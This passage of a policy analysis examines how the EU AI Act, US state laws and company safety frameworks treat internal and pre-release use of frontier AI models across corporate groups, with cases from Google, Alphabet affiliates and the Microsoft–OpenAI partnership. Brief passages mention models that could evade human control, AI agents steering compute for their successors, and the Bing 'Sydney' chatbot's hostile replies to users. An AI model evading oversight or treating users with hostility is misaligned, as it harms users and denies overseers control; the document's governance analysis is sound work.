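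The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and its definition of product-oriented research includes scaling up production. He draws two tests from these definitions, the scale of the work and its purpose. Deliberately training models to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour would probably be scientific research, while making better use of a company's AI chips would be product-oriented.

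Pistillo recognises that the comparison with chemicals has limits. Scientific research can be done on a large scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and the EU's data protection law sets no size limit when describing it. Purpose alone is not a clear test either, because a discovery about how models learn may later improve a product.

Pistillo reconciles these provisions by applying them in sequence. Before a company uses a system, Article 2(8) keeps its research and testing outside the Act. Once the company puts the system into service, internally or for customers, the Act applies to the system and the general-purpose model inside it, unless the company built and uses the model or system only for science. This reading works well for systems. But for models, a purely internal process that meets neither of the Commission's conditions could still be outside the Act, unless the sentence on systemic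 risk prevents that.

### Duties before a planned release

The question matters less if the developer plans to release the model in the EU, because some duties start before release. The European Commission treats a model's life as starting with the large pre-training run that gives it its general abilities. The provider must assess and reduce systemic risk throughout that life. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the 10^25 threshold, which may be before training ends.

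This is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), which exempts development before a model is on the market. According to Pistillo, if the Act covers a model because of a planned release, some duties apply to its development, but whether the Act covers a model that the company never intends to release is a separate question.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security bears on internal use in several places, according to Pistillo:

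- Signatories assess risk over the model's whole life, and continue with its development, release or use only if they find the systemic risks acceptable.
- The ability to automate AI research is one of the sources of systemic risk.
- The report on a model describes how people have used it, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models.
- The report also outlines how the signatory intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems.

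The code defines "use" as use by the signatory "or other actors", so for the report it shouldn't matter whether an affiliate belongs to the developer. If developer A's sister company B has been using A's model to help evaluate other models, A should describe that use. But the detailed report is due only when A places the model on the market, so regulators might not learn about B's use until months after it began.

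### Whether supplying a subsidiary counts as supply

The AI Act doesn't define "supply". The best available guidance is the European Commission's Blue Guide, which covers products in general. Under the Guide, making a product available requires an offer or agreement between two or more legal or natural persons to transfer ownership, possession or another right in the product. The transfer can be free, so a loan or gift is enough, and the agreement can be verbal. The product doesn't have to be physically handed over.

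A parent and its subsidiary are separate legal persons, and this definition makes no exception for companies with the same owner. If the parent lets the subsidiary use its model, even informally, the wording suggests the parent has made the model available. Large groups usually have written service agreements between their companies for tax and accounting reasons, and these would be good evidence of a transfer.

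A group could object that a supply between its own companies never reaches "the Union market". The subsidiary can't choose another supplier if the parent forbids it, no outsider can obtain the model, and the price may be only a bookkeeping entry. The Blue Guide offers some support, because it ties commercial activity to a business context and takes account of the supplier's intentions. But it also counts free supplies and doesn't require the two sides to be independent. The objection is reasonable in ordinary language but weaker under the guide.

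Under the guide, a transfer of intellectual property rights does not count as a supply. If a parent assigns the legal rights in a model to an Irish subsidiary but gives no one there access to it, the assignment alone is probably not a supply. If the subsidiary receives a copy of the weights or its staff receive logins, the exclusion shouldn't matter, because the subsidiary can then possess or use the model itself.

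Whether a parent and its subsidiary count as one person has little effect on whether the Act applies to an AI system. If they are separate, the parent has supplied the system to a deployer for first use. If they are one, the system is for the group's own use. Both count as putting the system into service, so the distinction mainly determines which company is the deployer. As under the state laws, a group could avoid both categories only by claiming to be one person for the first and separate persons for the second.

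Whether a model has been placed on the market can depend on whether the companies in a group count as separate persons. If they do, supplying the model from one to another in the course of business can place it on the market, even without Recital 97. If the group counts as one person, the model is on the market only under the recital or the Commission's conditions for internal processes.

The recital also refers to products and services for "third parties", and it is again unclear whether a subsidiary is one. If it is, the parent's coding assistant is itself a service to a third party and the model is plainly essential to it, so the exemption for internal processes would not cover the subsidiary's use. If it is not, the question is whether the assistant is essential to something the group provides to outsiders.

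The definitions are easier to apply outside the group. C, the investor with a licence, is a separate legal person and is not under common control with A. If A gives C's European engineers the model for ordinary work on C's services, A has supplied it. A could rely on Article 2(8) only for genuine testing before release. C becomes a deployer when it uses a system built on the model, and a provider when it sells such a system under its own name.

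D, the host, stores the weights on its computers, which resembles the transfer of possession described in the Blue Guide. But the AI Act requires a supply for distribution or use on the EU market, and D stores and runs the model only as a service to A. D is probably not a deployer either, because it does not use the system under its own authority. This changes if D's staff use the model for their own work or if D sells access to it.

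Whether an affiliate counts as part of the provider also matters when it modifies the model. The Commission treats further training by the provider, "or on behalf of the provider", as part of the same model's lifecycle. Another actor that modifies the model may become a provider itself. An affiliate that fine-tunes the model on the developer's instructions should count as acting on the provider's behalf. One that fine-tunes it for its own products looks more like another actor, even though the same parent owns both companies.

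### The 2026 amendment of Article 75

In 2026 the EU changed which authority supervises AI systems within a corporate group. The Commission's AI Office already supervised general-purpose models, and under the earlier Article 75 it could also monitor a system if the same provider had developed both the system and the model. It was unclear whether this applied to a group in which one company trains the model and another builds the system.

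During the negotiations, the European Parliament proposed extending the rule to providers in the same "group of undertakings", while the Council, which represents the member states, preferred the phrase "same undertaking". An undertaking in EU law is an economic unit that may consist of several legal entities. The agreed text uses the Council's phrase and gives the AI Office exclusive authority if the same provider developed both the model and the system, or if "providers forming part of the same undertaking" did.

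This wording appears in the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026), which records Parliament's vote of 16 June. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The AI Office's new powers have applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert.

If A trains a model and its sister company B builds an app on it, the AI Office now supervises both the model and B's app. If C builds the app, a national authority normally supervises the app, because a 25 percent stake does not usually make C and A one undertaking. The AI Office's authority also covers deployers, but only if they are the provider or belong to the same undertaking as the provider. Exceptions include systems in products under certain EU safety laws and systems for critical infrastructure,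 law enforcement and the administration of justice.

The amendment allocates supervision but doesn't define deployment. It applies only to systems that the Act already covers, so it can't bring an exempt internal use under the Act. It also doesn't settle whether transferring a model from one group company to another counts as supply.

Its wording, however, suggests that the legislators thought of providers and deployers as separate legal persons, and named the undertaking when they wanted to treat a group as a unit. The phrase "providers forming part of the same undertaking" makes sense only if one undertaking can contain several providers. The rule on deployers similarly assumes that a deployer can be a different company from the provider and still belong to the same undertaking. The inference is only moderately strong, because the legislators wrote these words two years after the original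 definitions and for a different purpose.

The amendment may matter more in practice than in theory because, for a system within its authority, the AI Office can question both the provider and an affiliate that uses the system, instead of leaving the affiliate to a national regulator. The Office can demand information, inspect premises in the EU, order a company to explain its systems, and impose periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily worldwide turnover.

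### An Irish subsidiary with early access

Suppose a company in California trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations and plans to release it in June. In March, it builds the model into a coding assistant under its own name. Two hundred engineers at its wholly owned Irish subsidiary start using the assistant to write software for the group's products. The model runs on computers in the United States, and no customer has access.

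| Reading | Provider of the assistant | Deployer | Is the model on the EU market in March? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and subsidiary are separate persons | Parent | Subsidiary | Probably, because the parent has supplied the assistant with the model inside it |
| The group counts as one | Parent, on behalf of the group | The group, with the parent as the likely company to answer for it | Yes on Pistillo's reading; on the Commission's, only if the work is essential to a product or affects people's rights |
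| The engineers are only testing the assistant | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | No |

The reading that treats affiliates as separate persons fits the text best. The definition of a provider refers to a legal person, the Blue Guide requires two persons, and the amended Article 75 implies that affiliates can have different roles. The subsidiary is the deployer because it directs its engineers' work. If the parent decided which tasks the engineers could give the assistant and managed their use of it, the system might be under the parent's authority, and the parent could be a deployer too.

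If the model is on the market in March, the parent needs an authorised representative in the EU before the engineers log in, which could be the Irish subsidiary. By then it also needs technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The summary could reveal the model three months before its planned release, much as a transparency report might in California. The parent probably had to notify the Commission much earlier, when it knew how much computing power it would use.

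If the subsidiary were a branch instead, the engineers would work directly for the parent and there would be no second legal person. The parent would be both provider and deployer of the assistant. Whether the model was on the market would then depend on Recital 97 and the Commission's conditions, even though the same people would be doing the same work.

The parent might try to avoid these questions by keeping the assistant away from Ireland until June and having its American staff run it and send the finished code to Dublin. But if the Irish engineers use that code, they are using the system's output in the EU, and Article 2(1)(c) could make the parent a deployer under the Act. The parent is less certain to be a provider as well, because putting a system into service for own use requires use "in the Union", and its staff would be using the assistant in California.

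## Google DeepMind's models across Google and Alphabet

Alphabet is a holding company whose largest subsidiary is Google LLC. It also owns all or part of several younger companies that are separate from Google, including Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and Isomorphic Labs, which designs medicines. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is part of Google. A new model can therefore spread from Google DeepMind to the rest of Google and to Alphabet's other companies before any customer sees it. Anthropic, in which Google has a minority stake, is outside the group.

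### Which company trains Gemini

Google DeepMind's staff work for more than one company. Google bought the London start-up DeepMind Technologies Limited in 2014. For several years Alphabet ran DeepMind separately from Google and grouped it with Waymo and other ventures in its accounts. In 2023 Alphabet merged DeepMind with Google Brain, an AI team inside Google. The London researchers became part of Google's organisation, but the UK company continued to exist. It has earned most of its income from research for other companies in the group.

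Under Google's general terms of service, customers contract with Google Ireland Limited in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and with Google LLC in most other places, rather than with Google DeepMind. Gemini's safety reports carry only the name "Google". Since 2023, Alphabet has recorded the cost of developing general-purpose AI models at group level, outside the results of Google's own businesses.

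The public documents don't show which legal entity trained a particular Gemini model. It was most likely Google LLC, but the UK company could also count as having trained the model if its staff ran the training. This matters more in California and New York, where the duties fall on whoever trained the model, than in the EU, where Google LLC could meet the definition of a provider even if the UK company did much of the work for it.

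A strict legal-entity test would treat staff within Google DeepMind as belonging to separate parties. If Google LLC trained a model, a colleague employed by the UK company would be a third party. The state laws' exception for developing and evaluating a model would cover much of that colleague's access, but probably not access for work on a successor model.

### Use inside the research unit

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that by October 2026 AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Both can be true because a model can write every line of a change that an engineer planned and corrected. The 88 percent figure implies that roughly one change in eight needed no such help.

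That month, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but did find that AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of Google DeepMind in August 2026. In a November interview, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the unit's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models.

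Both accounts can be true. AI may contribute a great deal to progress without making it faster than before, for instance if each new advance takes more work than the last. The difference matters because one of the thresholds in Google's safety rules depends on whether AI has substantially accelerated AI progress.

### Use in the rest of Google

Google's software engineers are a much larger group of users. AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code in 2024, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors*. The share was 50 percent in autumn 2025 and 75 percent by April 2026, with engineers approving the results, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Those percentages don't separate code generated by released Gemini models from code generated by versions no customer could use.

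AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a clearer case of use before release. An engineer gives it a program and an automatic way to score its performance. Gemini models propose changes, the system runs and scores each new version, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes.

By then, Google had spent more than a year using a scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found for its data centres. The rule assigns jobs to machines and recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips and found a 23 percent speedup for a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut the total training time by 1 percent. Google's cloud business began offering the agent to selected customers in December 2025, at least a year and a half after the scheduling rule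 went into use.

In this case the model's output spread much further than access to the model. The scheduling rule is short, ordinary code that the data centres can run without Gemini. Outside customers who rent Google's computers may also benefit from the extra capacity. California and New York define deployment by access to the model, so Google could sell results like these or share them across the whole group without deploying the model under either state's definition. The EU's AI Act could still apply if people in the EU used those results.

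### Waymo

Waymo has built on Google DeepMind's models at least twice. In October 2024 it described EMMA, a research model that plans a car's path from camera images. Waymo made EMMA by further training a small version of Gemini. Google had already released Gemini to the public, but Waymo apparently had a kind of access that Google did not generally sell.

In February 2026 Waymo announced a driving simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. Google had opened Genie 3 to paying US subscribers only in late January, after a preview for a small group. Adapting the model to produce driving scenes must have taken longer than the intervening week or so, so Waymo's engineers almost certainly had access before the public did.

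Neither example clearly falls under the frontier AI laws. The version of Gemini in EMMA was small enough to run on a phone, and there is no sign that training Genie 3 took close to 10^26 operations. Still, the examples show that Google passes models to a sister company, which may get them early or in a form that customers can't buy.

### Isomorphic Labs

Isomorphic Labs is harder to classify than a wholly owned subsidiary because it has sold shares to outsiders. Alphabet created it in 2021 to apply DeepMind's work on proteins to drug discovery. On 17 November 2026 it announced a $5 billion funding round led by the investment firms Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, with "continued significant investment from Alphabet" (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). Its other investors include Singapore's state-owned Temasek, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and the UK Sovereign AI Fund. The company had raised $2.1 billion less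 than six months earlier (Taylor, 2026).

Whether Isomorphic is still Google's affiliate depends on whether Alphabet controls it. *Alphabet spinoff Isomorphic Labs reportedly raising funding at up to $50B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) calls the company a spinoff, but that doesn't establish who holds the votes. The $5 billion in new money bought a tenth of the company if investors valued it at $50 billion including that money, or a fifth at half that valuation. Alphabet took part in the round, as did its investment arms GV and CapitalG. Alphabet therefore probably still has control, although votes and board seats need not match the money invested.

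Further rounds could end that control. Isomorphic would then stop being an affiliate, even if its scientists went on using the same models.

People and research, as well as shareholdings, connect the companies. Demis Hassabis, Isomorphic's founder and chief executive, also ran Google DeepMind until August 2026. Isomorphic and Google DeepMind jointly developed AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. When they announced it in May 2024, Isomorphic was already using it to design drugs. At first, outside scientists could use it only through a website that barred commercial work. Six months later, academics could request the model's weights.

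AlphaFold 3 is specialised and far too small to count as a frontier model. Isomorphic also has what it calls "proprietary agents", which reason about biological systems. These could run on Gemini, another company's model or one of Isomorphic's own. There appears to be no public evidence that Isomorphic has used an unreleased version of Gemini.

If it did, the boundary would matter for safety. A drug company may need detailed answers about toxic molecules or viruses, which public chatbots often refuse to give. Isomorphic would therefore have a legitimate reason to ask for a version with fewer restrictions. Whether Google's own rules required a review of that version would depend on whether Isomorphic counted as part of "Google".

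### The boundary in Google's Frontier Safety Framework

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the company's published policy on the most severe risks from its models. Its glossary defines an internal deployment as a release restricted to "Google employees" and an external one as a release to "entities outside of Google". It does not mention Alphabet.

The policy sets capability thresholds for several kinds of risk. Some concern people misusing a model for cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The others concern models that can speed up or automate AI research, or that could evade human control.

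When a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google promises to review the remaining risk before an external deployment, but not before an internal one. It considers background checks, access restrictions and similar controls enough to stop misuse by insiders. When a model reaches a threshold for AI research or loss of control, the review also applies to "high-risk" internal deployments, such as using the model to automate AI research or build internal security infrastructure.

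When Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the previous version in September 2025, they wrote of "large-scale internal deployments". Under that wording, the use of a model by tens of thousands of Google engineers might have needed a review because of their number. In the current version, scale is only one of the factors that reviewers weigh. Using a model to write code for Google Maps would not need a review, however many engineers did it, but a small team using one to automate AI research would.

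Under a literal reading of the glossary, a sister company's use is external. Waymo, for example, is a separate entity from Google, and its engineers are not Google employees. Before giving them a new frontier model that no other outsider had received, Google would have to test how close the model was to the thresholds, and a review would follow if it had reached one. For small, private releases to particular organisations, a governance body may accept the risk without the full tests. A trial with a few dozen scientists at Isomorphic could qualify for this exception, but access for all of Waymo's engineers probably would not.

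If "Google" is read loosely to mean the whole group, most of these checks no longer apply. Neither writing driving software nor designing drugs is one of the high-risk uses, so Isomorphic could receive a model that had reached the threshold for biological weapons without a review of the safeguards against misuse. Google would rely on background checks and access restrictions, which may not be the same at Isomorphic as at Google. A review would still be necessary if either company used the model to automate AI research and the model had reached the relevant threshold.

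The literal reading is better because "Google employees" is fairly precise. But Google applies the policy itself, and outsiders may never learn how it classified an affiliate. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section thin and notes that the policy relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. If Google also uses this policy to comply with California's SB 53, the interpretation has legal weight, because the law requires a large developer to follow its published framework.

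Timing is also a problem, because Google ties its full capability assessment to a model's first external deployment but reviews high-risk internal uses only if the model has reached a threshold. Google may not know whether the model has reached it until the assessment is done. It may test earlier, and it can use its own rate of progress as evidence about AI research capability. But an unreleased model could be doing AI research inside Google before the full assessment is due, while on the literal reading, a request for access from Waymo would make the assessment due at once.

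### How the state laws and the EU Act apply

The question of affiliates matters most before a model reaches any outsider. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Digital Journal, 2026) reports that Google released Gemini 4 Argon only to a limited group on 30 September 2026. If those users received it for ordinary work, rather than mainly to evaluate it, Google deployed the model that day under California's law. In that case, giving Waymo access later would not have required another transparency report, though giving it access in August, before the release, might have required the first one.

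The view that every affiliate is a third party also has a weakness when applied to a company as large as Google, which employs engineers through subsidiaries in many countries. On that view, Google LLC would deploy an unreleased model as soon as it let the staff of a German or Indian subsidiary use it for everyday coding. Almost any multinational developer would then have to publish a report before its own staff could start ordinary work with a new model. A court might hesitate to accept this result, although the wording of California's law still supports it.

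New York's definition of a person includes a group "acting in concert", which fits Isomorphic better than Waymo. Isomorphic and Google DeepMind developed AlphaFold 3 together and shared a chief executive, which was good evidence of concerted action. They no longer share a chief executive, and a court would need to find similar cooperation on the model in question.

Isomorphic and the original DeepMind company are in London, and Waymo is American, so giving them a model does not by itself supply it to the EU market, though the EU's AI Act may apply if people in the EU use the output. The case is more straightforward for Google's engineers in Dublin or Munich. Their everyday work probably meets the European Commission's "essential" condition, since AI generates three quarters of the company's new code.

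| User of an unreleased Gemini model | Google's framework | California and New York | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Internal; review only for high-risk uses of a model at a threshold | Mostly internal use or development | Often outside the EU, or exempt as development |
| Rest of Google | Internal, with the same limit | Internal for Google LLC's staff, disputable for its subsidiaries | Probably covers ordinary work by staff in the EU |
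| Waymo | External if read literally | Probably a deployment in California; less clear in New York | Mainly through output used in the EU |
| Isomorphic Labs | External if read literally, so safeguards against misuse apply | As for Waymo, but with a better argument in New York that it is part of the developer | Mainly through output used in the EU |

### Whether the group is one organisation

Alphabet has good reasons to treat its companies as one organisation. Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Alphabet and Google, and can be held responsible for what happens in either. Google's research unit and product teams already share security systems and policies. In its yearly report on responsible AI, Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, which approves model releases, and a Futures Council of senior Google staff. Alphabet could also have these bodies decide on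 access for Waymo and Isomorphic, which might be safer than letting each company set its own rules.

Corporate boundaries inside Alphabet are also easy to move. DeepMind, previously run as a separate business, became part of Google in 2023. Chronicle, a cybersecurity company, started as a sister company of Google in 2018 and joined Google's cloud business the next year. Changes like these are unlikely to make the same engineers safer users of a model.

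One argument on the other side is that each additional user of a model could misuse it or have a password stolen, and Alphabet had about 190,000 employees at the end of 2025. Another is that Alphabet's companies answer to different regulators. Transport regulators oversee Waymo, while medicines regulators decide whether Isomorphic may test its drugs on people. Safety officials at these agencies may know nothing about an unreleased model that a company has used in its work.

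Outside shareholders strengthen this argument. Waymo has had them since 2020, and Isomorphic now has many. The directors of a part-owned company have to consider the interests of all its shareholders, so Alphabet can't always direct such a company as it could a department. Owning shares in Isomorphic gives MGX or Temasek no right to use Gemini. But if Waymo or Isomorphic had a copy of unreleased weights, Google would depend on that company's security and its willingness to report incidents.

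DeepMind's history shows why outsiders may care about the boundary between affiliated companies. When it worked with British hospitals, DeepMind promised that patient data would never be connected to Google accounts or services. In 2018 Google announced that it would take over the team behind DeepMind's hospital app. Privacy campaigners, who had seen the separation between the two Alphabet companies as a safeguard, objected that this broke the promise.

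The case for treating Google DeepMind and the rest of Google as one organisation is strong, because they share managers, systems and a safety policy. The case is weaker for Waymo and weakest for Isomorphic. Google could remove much of the uncertainty by naming Alphabet's other companies in its framework and requiring a review before any of them receives an unreleased model. Those companies could still share Alphabet's security rules, but one with its own staff, products and investors would not gain access merely because Alphabet owned most of its shares.

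## Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models

Microsoft gets OpenAI's models under a contract, whereas Waymo and Isomorphic Labs get Google DeepMind's from within their own corporate group. The contract's terms have included rights to models that OpenAI builds only for its own use. Microsoft also owns about a quarter of OpenAI and is its main cloud provider, so it is both the investor with a licence (C) and the host (D).

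OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). But the two companies have described their agreements mostly in short announcements, so some conclusions about Microsoft's rights depend on the wording of a sentence or two.

### The agreements up to January 2025

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1 billion, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies," with Microsoft as its preferred partner for bringing them to market. OpenAI's charter describes AGI (artificial general intelligence) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

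In 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Other companies could still use the model through OpenAI's API, but only Microsoft could build the model itself into its products. In January 2023 Microsoft said it would invest several billion dollars more in OpenAI and planned to use OpenAI's models throughout its consumer and business products. Neither the 2019 nor the 2023 announcement mentioned unreleased models, although Microsoft already had one by January 2023.

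If OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI, a decision the board alone could make, Microsoft would have kept the existing models but risked losing access to later ones, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI itself.

In January 2025 Microsoft (2025) said that until 2030 it had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property (IP), "inclusive of model and infrastructure", for use in products such as its Copilot assistants. The statement didn't limit these rights to released models, but it did tie them to Microsoft's products. It is unclear whether the rights covered a model that only Microsoft's engineers used.

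### Internal models in the October 2025 agreement

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The agreement divides Microsoft's rights into two groups with different end dates.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products last through 2032. They include models that OpenAI develops after reaching AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails" that the announcement doesn't specify. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research last through 2030 or until an independent panel of experts verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first.

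OpenAI (2025) defines research IP as the confidential methods behind the development of its models and systems, and gives "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example. The agreement therefore explicitly covers internally deployed models and gives Microsoft rights to them.

The next sentence makes the extent of those rights less clear. It excludes model weights, architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning models from research IP, and under it Microsoft keeps its rights to all of these. But an internal model has weights too, so it seems to fall under both research IP and the exclusion.

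The exclusion starts with "Beyond that", which probably means "apart from such models". If so, research IP includes internal-only models and their weights. Alternatively, research IP may exclude all weights, and the example may refer only to the know-how behind internal models.

If the panel verified AGI in 2028, for example, the first reading would mean that Microsoft lost its rights to internal-only models that year but kept its rights to other models until the end of 2032. On the second reading, Microsoft would keep its rights to the weights of both kinds of model and lose only its rights to the methods. The first reading fits the text better because the example refers to models, not the methods for making them. On both readings, Microsoft has some rights to internal models until the research rights end.

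If OpenAI has finished a model and plans to sell it in three months, the model isn't intended only for internal deployment, so it probably falls under the rights that last through 2032. But OpenAI's plans can change. It might postpone a release indefinitely, or decide to sell a model it built for its own researchers, and it's unclear from the announcement whether different rights would then apply.

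Microsoft may also have a right to a model before it can use the model. The announcement sets no deadline for OpenAI to hand over a new model and doesn't specify whether Microsoft receives the weights, a login or both. If a licence alone made a model "available" under California's SB 53, OpenAI would count as deploying every internal model to Microsoft as soon as training finished. It makes more sense to date deployment from when Microsoft can use the model.

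The agreement also lets Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with others. If it uses OpenAI's IP to do so before anyone declares AGI, its models are subject to limits on computing power, which OpenAI describes as far above what leading models needed at the time. Microsoft trains its own models, called MAI, so it is a rival developer as well as a customer. Microsoft's researchers could use an unreleased OpenAI model to help build a competing one, and the public terms don't appear to rule this out.

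### The April 2026 amendment and the July report

Early in 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and partners, Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that nothing had changed and that Microsoft still had its exclusive licence and its access to IP across OpenAI's models.

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's IP stopped being exclusive on 27 April. Under the amended agreement, Microsoft keeps its licence "for models and products" through 2032, but OpenAI may now give similar rights to others (Microsoft, 2026). PPC Land points out that the new licensees could include rival cloud providers. Each one would raise the same question about early access as Microsoft does.

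The April announcement doesn't mention research IP, internal models or the AGI panel, and the public documents don't show whether the October terms on research still apply. They may, since the announcement describes an amendment. But the companies also presented the amendment as a simplification, and it made OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments independent of its technological progress, so the companies may have dropped other terms that depended on AGI.

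Two days later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, took a broad view of the licence on an earnings call. He described a royalty-free frontier model "with all the IP rights" until 2032 and added, "we fully plan to exploit it" (Microsoft, 2026). "All the IP rights" might include research, but he was speaking to investors, not defining contract terms.

The amended agreement also gives Microsoft a practical reason to have models early. OpenAI's products must ship first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. Azure's engineers normally need to install and test a large model before launch day to offer it then. Fitting a model to a new kind of chip takes further work, and Microsoft told investors after the quarter to June 2026 that its own Maia 200 chips now run OpenAI models too.

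On 28 July 2026, Malik (2026) reported in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* that the companies had revised their partnership "again". He lists the same terms as the April amendment: a non-exclusive licence through 2032, new products released first on Azure, a cap on OpenAI's payments to Microsoft and no more payments from Microsoft to OpenAI. He gives no date for a new agreement, and there appears to be no other report of one. The article is most likely a late account of the April amendment.

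| Agreement | What Microsoft may use | Until | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 and 2023 | OpenAI's pre-AGI technology, with an exclusive licence to GPT-3 from 2020 | No public date in the announcements; OpenAI's board could end access to later models by declaring AGI | Not mentioned, but Microsoft received GPT-4 early |
| January 2025 description | IP including models and infrastructure, for Microsoft's products | 2030 | Not mentioned or excluded |
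| October 2025 | Models and products; research | 2032 for models and products; 2030 or verified AGI for research | Internal-only models named as research |
| April 2026 | Models and products, no longer exclusively | 2032 | Not mentioned; the research terms may continue |

### Early access to GPT-4

Microsoft was already using GPT-4 in the months before OpenAI released it in March 2023. Jordi Ribas, who led Microsoft's search business, later wrote that OpenAI had shared its next model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022. Microsoft used it in at least two quite different ways.

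Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft tested an early, text-only version of GPT-4 for research while OpenAI was still developing it. They gave the model problems in mathematics, programming, medicine and law, and concluded in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, published in March 2023, that it could reasonably count as an early and incomplete form of AGI. They also asked it three times over a month to write code that draws a unicorn. The drawings improved as OpenAI refined the model, so the researchers were evidently using successive versions.

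Microsoft also used GPT-4 in a product before OpenAI announced the model. On 7 February 2023, five weeks before the announcement, Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The preview's users did not know they were talking to an unreleased model, because Microsoft confirmed only on the day of the announcement that Bing had been using a version of GPT-4 "customized for search" (Peters, *The Bing AI bot has been secretly running GPT-4*).

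The Bing chatbot soon became known for hostile and erratic replies. OpenAI had warned Microsoft to move slowly to avoid such replies, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Warren summarises in *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses*. Microsoft went ahead anyway, which suggests that once Microsoft had the model, OpenAI could advise on its release but not control it.

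Under today's state laws, a developer could treat access like that of Bubeck's team as evaluation rather than deployment. Giving Microsoft the model to build into Bing would be deployment, because Microsoft combined the model with its own software. The laws would not have applied to GPT-4 itself, however, because its training took about 2 × 10^25 operations by outside estimates, well below the 10^26 threshold.

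### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft (2023) told the UK government, before that year's AI Safety Summit, that it and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. If a model reached a threshold, the board would review it before its "first release or downstream deployment". The review included looking for capabilities that nobody had yet identified. The board reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

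"Downstream deployment" would include putting an OpenAI model into a Microsoft product, so the procedure applied regardless of which company released the model or whether Microsoft counted as part of OpenAI's organisation. Unlike the state laws, it continued to apply when the model passed from the developer to a licensee.

In late 2022, Microsoft did not follow the review requirement when it tested a version of GPT-4 with Bing users in India before the board had reviewed the model. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the test in 2026. She said that the model itself did not pose a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents and have safety processes that people reliably followed.

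Campbell was a witness in a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk filed in 2024 against OpenAI, two of its leaders and Microsoft. Musk accused them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, and the trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a New Yorker investigation that gave more detail about the test. OpenAI had reportedly advised Microsoft against it. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI board member, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, hadn't mentioned it. Microsoft's spokesman Frank Shaw at first told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had.

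Microsoft's confirmation and Campbell's testimony make it fairly certain that the test took place without prior review. The evidence that OpenAI advised against the test, and of what its directors knew, is weaker because Madhyamam's account is second-hand.

Some chats linked to the test are even less conclusive. On 23 November 2022, a user in India posted disturbing replies from a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney, one of which called the user "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. Microsoft had told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with "earlier models". The name Sydney therefore covered more than one model, and the posts don't show which one produced the replies.

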